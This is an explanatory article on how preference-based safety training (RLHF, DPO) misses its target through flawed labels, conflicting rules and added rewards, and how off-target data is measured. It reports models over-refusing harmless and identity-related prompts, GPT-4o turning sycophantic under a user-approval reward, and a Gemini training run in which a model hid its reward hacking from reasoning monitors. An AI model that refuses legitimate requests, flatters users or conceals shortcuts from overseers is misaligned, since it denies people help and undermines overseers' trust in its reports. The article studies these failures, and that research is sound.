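# Misspecified objectives in preference-based safety training and how much off-target data methods tolerate

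## What does preference-based safety training optimise, and where can it miss its target?

Preference-based safety training teaches a language model which requests to decline and how to answer the rest. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark one response in each pair as better, and train the model to favour the marked ones. This training comes after pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. Developers use the comparisons to teach what the examples leave open, such as when the model should refuse and in what tone. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

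The target objective is safe behaviour as the developers define it. The model learns from labels, and the behaviour those labels actually reward is the expressed objective. A gap between the two objectives is one form of misspecification, which is a mismatch between what a training method assumes and what is true, or between what it optimises and what its developers intend.

### Preference pairs and two datasets of them

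A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Much of the evidence on how such pairs work in safety training comes from two public datasets.

The older one, HH-RLHF, comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counts as the worse of the pair. Three rounds of collection yielded about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

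*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset built around harmful requests. The dataset contains 44,600 prompts, 166,800 preference comparisons, and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels covering 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also gave single overall verdicts that weighed one against the other.

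### From pairs to a trained model

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some assumption about how quality turns into choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score r, its reward, and sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance. These chances depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The formula also allows for disagreement. At a gap of 1, about 27 labels in 100 will favour the response with the lower reward even when nobody has made a mistake.

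Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset, where x is the prompt; in other words, it looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. The language model π then generates responses of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

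average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is the model before preference training, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the main reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, so a language model that moves far from the reference can get high scores for poor responses.

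The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward r, the model that does best under the penalised objective has the form

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

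Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the language model alone:

loss = −log σ(β · g), with

g = log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)].

The margin, g, measures how strongly the model being trained favours the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so every margin is zero. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes 1.39. With β at 0.5, that margin implies a 67% chance that the chosen response is preferred, compared with 53% when β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference before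 the loss levels off. The formula has no explicit penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model builds in the KL constraint.

Neither RLHF nor DPO contains a term for safety. Swap the chosen and rejected responses and the same loss trains the opposite behaviour just as readily. (How hard a single wrong pair pulls depends on the gradient of the loss, and there the methods differ.)

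### One harmful request, from policy to behaviour

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) documents OpenAI's whole safety training process in unusual detail. The policy it describes covers, for example, a user's request for methods of self-harm.

The chain begins with written policy. A content policy sorts the request into a category, and a behaviour policy assigns that category a type of response. Here the response is a "soft refusal", which declines to give methods but acknowledges the user's emotional state. A request for a story whose main character dies by suicide falls in a neighbouring category, where the model should comply. Policies of this sort are now partly public; OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An error in the policy, such as a misplaced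 category boundary, carries through to every later stage.

Somebody must then turn policy into instructions for annotators. Mu and colleagues asked theirs to collect four responses per prompt and rate each from 1 to 7. For requests that call for a flat refusal, a simplified version of the rule gives 7 to a short apology with a statement of inability, deducts a point for each flaw, such as a judgemental tone, and gives 1 to disallowed content. Bai and colleagues gave looser instructions and mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a language model instead of people to judge harmlessness by written principles. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to determine what harm is.

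The self-harm example went wrong at the labelling stage. In one of the OpenAI experiments, some annotators favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. This presumably looked like good care to an American annotator, but the number is useless to a user in another country.

The next step turns ratings into comparisons and discards the reasons behind the ratings. Four rated responses give at most six pairs, each recording only which response was preferred. If the preferred responses tend to be kind and also include a US phone number, both features explain the labels equally well, and the loss provides no basis for choosing between them. The strength of a preference can also be lost. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference, then counted the rest equally.

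After the first reinforcement-learning run on human-labelled data, Mu and colleagues' model unexpectedly refused every harmless prompt in the test set. The annotators had been told to collect varied responses, but not how many harmless prompts should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third did. The data therefore contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The team added refusals as low-ranked responses to all the harmless prompts and trained again. In a human evaluation, the retrained model still refused about 15% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness.

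In its June 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal but some regressions in how the model responds when users discuss suicide and self-harm. Changes to the standing instructions in its chat product largely fixed these regressions, and the company was working on a remedy in training. Such a regression appears in the model's final behaviour, and a developer cannot tell from that behaviour alone which step in the process needs fixing.

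### Four kinds of mismatch

Preference-based safety training can miss its target because some labels are flipped at random, some pairs were labelled according to a different objective, the target itself is badly written, or the loss or model cannot represent the right answer. It helps to distinguish these causes because they can produce similar failures, but better labelling fixes only some of them.

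A random flip happens when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button, so that the chosen and rejected responses change places regardless of their content. These flips have no common direction. If 20 pairs in 100 are flipped, the other 80 outweigh them, so the training signal is weaker but still favours the right responses. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the share of noisy pairs in common use at 20–40%, meaning pairs whose label contradicts a trusted standard. They simulated three kinds of noise: flips at a fixed rate, flips that become more likely as two responses get closer in quality, and errors from an imperfect reward model. At equal rates, all three did similar harm. None of the three favours a particular wrong answer, so this result does not show that only the rate of noise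 matters.

Preference pairs labelled for a different objective can be off-target in a consistent direction. Ji and colleagues illustrate their labelling scheme with a request for effective poisons, to which one response complies and the other declines. The compliant response wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on safety. Neither label is an error, but the helpfulness label would be off-target in a safety dataset. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance when judging the other. Random noise in a minority of labels could lower accuracy towards chance, but not below it. They also found that reward models trained on both kinds of data could learn to judge both qualities, and that larger models did so more easily. Mixing objectives therefore does not necessarily ruin training when the prompt shows which one applies.

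Mixing up label conventions by accident can have the same effect as a rival objective. Ji and colleagues' notation for harmlessness data gives the "winning" symbol to the more harmful response, and HH-RLHF's red-teamers also picked the more harmful response. Anyone who pools such data with ordinary comparisons and forgets to reverse the order will mark the more harmful response as preferred in every safety pair.

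If annotation guidelines specify the target badly, annotators can follow them perfectly and still produce the wrong model. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, for example, list an answer to a question about what some profane words are as an unsafe response. A developer who wants to serve translators or language learners might well say that this label encourages over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. If annotators follow the guideline, no pairs are off-target when measured against it, so more careful annotation would only teach the mistake more reliably.

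The remaining kind of mismatch can arise even when every pair is sound. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of response probabilities. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) illustrates the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Its toy model has a single adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The dataset mostly compares the first response with the third. Those labels correctly favour the first, so DPO raises the parameter. This makes the best response less likely, ranks the second-best above it, and lowers the average reward. In the self-harm example,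 the three responses could be a curt refusal, a compassionate refusal and a list of methods. Many correct comparisons between the curt refusal and the list could, in such a model, make the compassionate refusal less likely.

A one-parameter model proves that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence from full-sized models. It ranked pairs by how badly a model trained on other pairs predicted their labels. Across four models and two datasets, DPO worked better without the hardest pairs. The best share of data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion, which suggests that some pairs were beyond the smaller models' capacity. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not restore performance, and the paper takes this as a sign that mislabelling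 was not the main cause. Flipping them all would also fail if only some were wrong, but together with the effect of model size, the result makes label error unlikely to explain all of the harm.

The over-refusing model at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases. Each of its labels may have been right on its own, but the imbalance among them still rewarded refusal itself. It most resembles the case where another objective determines which response in a pair is preferred, except that the problem can't be traced to any single pair.

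### What it means to tolerate off-target data

The contamination ratio ε is the share of pairs in a dataset that are off-target, and S(ε) is the safety score of a model trained on that dataset. The loss from contamination is S(0) − S(ε). Tolerance can be measured as a rate, the points of safety score lost for each percentage point added to ε. If a model scores 90 after training on clean data and 87 when 20% of the pairs are off-target, it has lost an average of 0.15 points per percentage point. Tolerance can also be measured as a limit, the largest ε at which the loss stays within an amount the developer accepts. Degradation is graceful if the rate stays low and fairly steady as ε grows, but not if a small increase in ε causes a sharp drop in the score.

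Gao, Alon and Metzler measured such a curve, though for summarisation and helpful dialogue rather than safety. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO, raised the noise rate in steps up to 50%, and measured how often its responses beat those of the SFT model according to a larger reward model, which they treated as ground truth. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training was still beneficial on balance at 45% noise but harmful at 50%. Whether this counts as tolerant depends on how noisy a real dataset is.

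The choice of score matters as much as the curve. If the score covered only harmful requests, the OpenAI model that refused everything would have ranked first. Mu and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the share of responses free of disallowed content and the share of harmless prompts answered, which falls to zero if either share does. In the human evaluation, their corrected safety-trained model scored 91.7 on this measure, and the model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8. But all of the safety-trained model's responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 93.6% for the helpfulness-only model.

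Experimenters also have to decide whether to replace good pairs with off-target ones or add off-target pairs to the existing data. Replacing good pairs removes correct examples as well as adding wrong ones, so the two designs may give different results at the same ε. Experimenters also need to state which data ε is a fraction of. If every safety comparison in the OpenAI reward model's data had been off-target, ε would have been 1% when measured over the whole dataset, but 100% when measured over the part that taught the model when to refuse.

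## Why do safety labels come to express other objectives?

In the best-documented cases, safety labels usually came to express another objective because of how developers designed the data, and few cases resulted from careless annotation. Annotators and models usually did what the instructions asked, but developers had left safety undefined, written conflicting rules, added a second source of reward, or built pairs in which something other than safety predicted the label.

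### Harmlessness without a definition

The crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF had no definition of harm to work from, and developers have since trained more than 200 public models on the dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset to find out how the crowdworkers had interpreted the task.

The audit first used a clustering algorithm to sort the red-teaming attempts into ten topics, including theft, violence, drugs, privacy, racist language, harmful pranks and one labeled "irrelevant". Some workers tried to provoke harm with requests about bestiality or violent crime, while another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels, so a comparison about soup counts as much in training as one about violent crime.

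The auditors then hand-sorted 4,200 of the chosen responses, a tenth of those in the harmlessness portion. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced gibberish, repeated the question or misunderstood it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but were chosen because the alternative was worse. Each conversation had one reading, so the exact shares depend on the auditors' judgement, but the acceptable group is so small that moderate disagreement would still leave most of the chosen responses unacceptable.

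Few of these labels are errors. A worker who has to choose between gibberish and a racist joke is right to call the gibberish less harmful. The collection procedure made such choices common, because each red-teaming conversation continued from the response the worker had picked as more harmful and so tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this kind of data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

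Safety labels start to express other objectives when training treats a relative judgement as an absolute one. In the DPO recipe that Rafailov and colleagues used, the model is first trained with SFT on the chosen responses. SFT doesn't compare responses, so it trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including gibberish and racist jokes. DPO does compare the chosen response with the rejected one, but in nearly half of the sampled harmlessness conversations the chosen response shows a model failing to understand. "Appear confused" therefore explains many of the labels as well as "decline harmful requests" does.

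Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from the data by applying this recipe to three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. None had undergone extensive safety training, so any refusals would come mostly from HH-RLHF. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness portion alone, another on the full dataset, and a third after removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They scored the models on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them, and took 25 responses to each prompt.

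| Model | Helpfulness only: refusals of safe / unsafe prompts | Full dataset: safe / unsafe | Identity terms removed: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0% / 0% | 34% / 61% | 23% / 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0% / 1% | 16% / 44% | 17% / 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0% / 1% | 26% / 63% | 21% / 59% |

The harmlessness data clearly taught the models to refuse, and they refused unsafe prompts about two to three times as often as safe ones. But the auditors counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a model also uses when it apologises for not understanding the question. GPT-2 large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. So some of the responses counted as safety in the table are probably expressions of confusion that the models learned from the chosen responses.

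Refusals also varied by identity group. In HH-RLHF, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness prompts. To see whether this affected the models, the auditors took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each identity term in turn. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. For "older" and "young" the rates were 20% and 30%. The crowdworkers had mentioned some groups in provocative prompts far more than others, though no annotator had marked a pair on the principle that questions about Black people are dangerous.

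Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. This supports the explanation but does not settle it, because the filter also removed safety examples, and that alone would make a model refuse less. Refusals fell by 31% on safe prompts and 20% on unsafe ones in GPT-2 large, and by 17% and 5% in OPT. Both models became somewhat better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones, but Pythia did not.

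These models are small, but when the group mentioned and the provocation predict the labels equally well, a larger model has no additional information to tell which one the labels are meant to track. The audit also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset and found that half of them mention a trade-off in which more safety means less helpfulness. When a model refuses a harmless question because it contains the word "Muslim", the data is a better explanation than this trade-off.

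### Written rules that conflict

Writing the rules down is the natural remedy for an undefined target. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well such rules work in hard cases. The researchers, who worked through the Anthropic Fellows Program with co-authors at Anthropic and elsewhere, mainly studied the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification then public.

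They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had displayed in real conversations, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization". They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had language models write requests for which no response could fully serve both values. In one such request, someone about to face a company board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Further versions of each request leaned towards one of the two values. After they removed unusable and near-duplicate requests, about 300,000 remained.

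Twelve models from four companies responded to these requests, and a scoring model rated how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Three judge models then assessed whether responses from the five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. A response failed if a majority of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

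In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models failed on 1.1%. The figure was 5.1% in a sample where the models disagreed strongly, and it rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. If five quite different responses all break the rules, a likely reason is that no response could have followed them. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions between rules when they read individual cases. One rule requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while the safety rules restrict risky information. These can conflict when a request might come from a researcher or from somebody dangerous, because a helpful response breaks the safety rules and a refusal breaks the rule about intentions.

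These percentages are only a rough guide to how often the rules conflict. Five models from one company share much of their training and can fail together even when the rules are consistent. The requests were also designed to force trade-offs, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower. But preference data for safety concentrates on borderline requests, so its rate could be closer to the experiment's.

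The judges' disagreements are more relevant to labels, since developers increasingly use language models to apply written rules to training data. All three judges had the full text of the Model Spec, but each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 judge found no false statement in it and passed it, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. If a developer had used these judges to label preference pairs, some of the labels would have depended on which judge was used, even though the rules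 were the same.

Rules can also fail to determine which response is better even when they don't contradict one another. When a user who felt in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges rated all the responses compliant, which is reasonable, but a preference label has to mark one response as better. If both responses satisfy the rules, the judge chooses based on length, warmth or personal taste, and the resulting label is indistinguishable from any other safety label in the dataset. Separate labels for safety and helpfulness would at least show which of the two determined the preference.

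### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

A developer who has settled on a target can still dilute it by rewarding something else at the same time. The best public example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In the reinforcement-learning stage of such an update, several reward signals score each response on criteria such as correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and user approval. The weights on these signals shape the resulting model. For the April update, the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of fresh data, user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

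The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI treats these as safety concerns because they bear on mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It judged that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal, based on user feedback, probably amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

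A small calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid response one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering response two points above the candid one. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid response leads by

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w.

The candid response beats the flattering one as long as w is below one third. If w starts at 0.25, two different changes could each raise it by 0.05 and, on their own, leave the candid response ahead. Together they raise w to 0.35, and the flattering response wins. A developer who tests each change separately would not see this reversal.

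OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch looked good, but none of those that governed deployment measured sycophancy, even though the company's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch based on that result, a decision it later called wrong. The trials relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was much the same information that the new reward signal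 used, so a model trained to win approval could be expected to do well in the trials.

The company's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller account added tests for sycophancy to the launch process and committed the company to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Neither document reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it remains unknown how much of the shift that signal caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

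Thumbs-up votes rate single responses, so this case did not involve mislabelled pairs. But the same people also supply side-by-side preferences, and they can vote against refusals for the same reason they vote for flattery. A vote shows that a response pleased someone, but not whether it was safe for them, which may not become clear until long after the conversation.

### Pairs whose label follows the author

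Many developers no longer collect comparisons from people. A cheap alternative is to pair a response from a stronger model, marked as chosen, with one from the model in training, marked as rejected. This assumes that the stronger model nearly always writes the better response. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this method was among the worst ways to build pairs for safety training.

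They took six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and gave each the same SFT, half of it on safety data. They then built several sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts, drawn from a public safety dataset, and trained each model on each set with DPO. The sets differed only in the source of the responses and the method of choosing between them. After training, they tested every model on 100 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm, and the attack success rate is the share of responses rated 5.

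| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success rate | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the original dataset | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's response | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar-sized models, by reward model | Worst of the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pair, human label | Original pair, human label | 26% | 4–41% |
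| Best of eleven models, by reward model | Worst of the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Model's own best, by reward model | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

Pairs made entirely from a model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. A second set of runs with prompts from HH-RLHF supported the same conclusion. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general-purpose prompts and general benchmarks, the different ways of constructing pairs gave similar results. For Llama 3.1, average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.58. A developer choosing between them by general benchmark scores would not have seen the difference in safety.

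The training loss helps to explain what went wrong. DPO's loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the model's own responses were used as both chosen and rejected. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but was much less accurate when one model had written both.

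In terms of DPO's formula, this looks like a shortcut. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the model can get a large margin by making text in GPT-4o's style more likely and text in its own style less likely, whatever the text is about. The gradient from a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(β · g), which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.01, or 2% of its initial value, by the time the loss on that pair is 0.01. Even if the pair contains a good lesson about safety, the model learns little of it once it has fit the style difference.

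A rule that always rejects the model's own response rejects it even when it is a sound refusal. These models had already been trained on safety examples in SFT, so some of their responses were presumably sound refusals. In those pairs the label does not follow from safety, so the pairs are off-target in the strict sense.

The paper's results point more specifically to labelling by source than to mixing sources, the cause emphasized in its title and much of its argument. When a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of eleven models, the attack success rate was less than half that of the GPT-4o pairs, even though the data came from more sources than in any other condition. The model's own responses still did better, by 2 to 15 percentage points. Mixing may therefore be harmful in itself, though a reward model that usually prefers the stronger models would also leave some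 link between source and label.

It is still unclear exactly what the models picked up on. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs that compared human-chosen responses with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they stripped out stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, even a nine-point gap could well be chance. None of the three changes clearly helped, so a developer can't count on removing the shortcut by cleaning up the obvious differences.

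Across all the models and data constructions, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses moderately well. It was higher when the classifier could hardly separate them, perhaps because the two responses in each pair differed too little in safety for the model to learn anything from them.

The ranking also depends on how one measures an attack's success. Wang and colleagues report a second, keyword-based rate, which counts an attack as successful if the response lacks a stock refusal phrase. On this measure, the pool of eleven models had the lowest rate, or tied for it, with every model trained. For Mistral 7B v0.3, its rate was 12%, compared with 68% for training on the model's own responses. GPT-4o had judged only 3% of responses from the model trained on its own responses to be fully harmful, so that model had presumably learned to avoid harm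 without using stock refusals. The GPT-4o rate is the better guide to harm, but it counts only the worst responses, so a model that often scored 4 out of 5 would look safe. This model's average score of 1.30 makes that unlikely here.

### A penalty that reached the wrong text

A developer can also apply the right objective to the wrong thing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google trained a model with a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally also covered the reasoning that the model writes before its final response.

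*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that fed into no production model. The run used reinforcement learning with a penalty and no preference pairs, but it is relevant here because Google measured both the behaviour it wanted to discourage and the behaviour it actually discouraged, which few developers have done in public. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that are typical of hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

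To anyone monitoring the run by reading the model's reasoning, the problem would have appeared to shrink by more than half while it was growing. Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

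Preference labels could go wrong in the same way. Suppose two responses to a programming task both cheat on the tests, but only one discloses it. An annotator told to mark down cheating will notice it in the honest response and may miss it in the other. If so, the label favours the response that hid the cheating, even though the annotator followed the guideline as well as anyone could from the text alone.

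## How can off-target content be measured before training?

To measure the contamination ratio ε directly, a developer would need a second label for every pair from someone who applied only the target objective. No large dataset has such labels, so developers have to estimate ε. They can consult other judges, compare similar pairs within the dataset, look for features that predict the label, or examine how the model they are about to train represents the data internally. (Some robust losses also yield an estimate of ε, but only during training.) These methods measure different things, and their estimates can differ several-fold on the same dataset.

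### A vote by other reward models

The simplest check is whether other judges would have given the same label. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) ran this check on HH-RLHF with eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark. A model agreed with the human label if it scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

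| Reward models that agree with the label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | If each model flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 35.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 63.3% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 0.4% |

For 39% of the harmlessness labels and 21% of the helpfulness labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label. The 39% is a poor estimate of ε, because eight coin flips would produce three or fewer agreements for 36% of labels. The 8% of harmlessness labels that no model agreed with is more informative, because it is about 20 times what chance would produce.

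To find out why the disagreements occurred, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three people label them again. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could say that both responses were good or both bad, and they explained their answers. Among the pairs where no reward model supported the original label and the new annotators also opposed it, 64% of the original labels were plain mistakes. In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the chosen response suggested board games again.

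Elsewhere, mistakes were rare, accounting for only 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed with one another. Of these disagreements, 37% were about how serious a flaw had to be before it mattered, 29% were about which criteria to apply, and 28% were about matters of taste such as travel tips. Many harmlessness pairs had no right answer. When a majority called both responses bad, three quarters of the time it was because both gave harmful advice or both were wrong or irrelevant. This fits the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, which found few acceptable responses among those the crowdworkers had chosen. A reward model still has to score one bad response above the other, so its vote on such a pair is weak evidence about the label.

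Counting disagreements therefore overstates the number of errors. If the 64% held for every harmlessness label without support, plain mistakes in that group would make up about 5% of the harmlessness data. This is far below 39%, though the estimate comes from a small sample and excludes mistakes in the other groups.

Agreement can also mislead, because reward models are trained on their own preference data, which may have the same biases as HH-RLHF. If the crowdworker chose a confident answer over a cautious one and all eight models score it higher, the pair passes even if the developer wanted caution.

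Yeh and colleagues used the vote to clean the dataset, flipping the labels that no model supported, removing the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes and keeping the rest. With GPT-4o as judge, a Llama 3 8B model trained on the cleaned data won or tied on 77 of 100 prompts against the same model trained on the original data. It also predicted test labels with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data. But each model was apparently tested on labels from its own version of the dataset, and labels that a committee has made more uniform are easier to predict.

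### Contradictions between similar pairs

If two requests are nearly alike, their labels should follow the same rule. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to look for labels that clash with those of similar pairs. The Shapley value measures what one record contributes by averaging its effect over every subset of the other records. Calculating it exactly would require retraining the model on every subset, with and without the record. The paper's method replaces retraining with prompting and tests the effect of one record at a time.

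For each preference pair, their method works as follows:

1. It finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. It shows a 9-billion-parameter model both responses and notes the probability that the model gives to the human label.
3. It repeats the question 15 times, each time with one of the similar pairs and its label as a worked example.
4. It averages the changes in log-probability and compares the result with the averages for the neighbouring pairs.

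A label that contradicts its neighbours loses probability when the model is given those neighbours. Among the labels that lost the most relative to their neighbours, the typical probability dropped from about 17% to 4%. The method flags these labels and also those that gain an unusual amount, which are suspicious because they tend to start from a very low probability. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compares each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicts it most and judges whether either label is wrong.

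Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 pairs in the HH-RLHF training data this way. Gemini found the flagged pair faulty in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for randomly chosen pairs. Some errors were safety inversions, where a crowdworker had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

The 15% is the more useful number for estimating ε because it comes from a random sample. If that rate held throughout the training data, about 24,000 pairs would have wrong labels. The audit identified 3,873, or roughly a sixth. The audit is useful for finding where errors cluster, but fixing everything it found would leave most of the errors in place.

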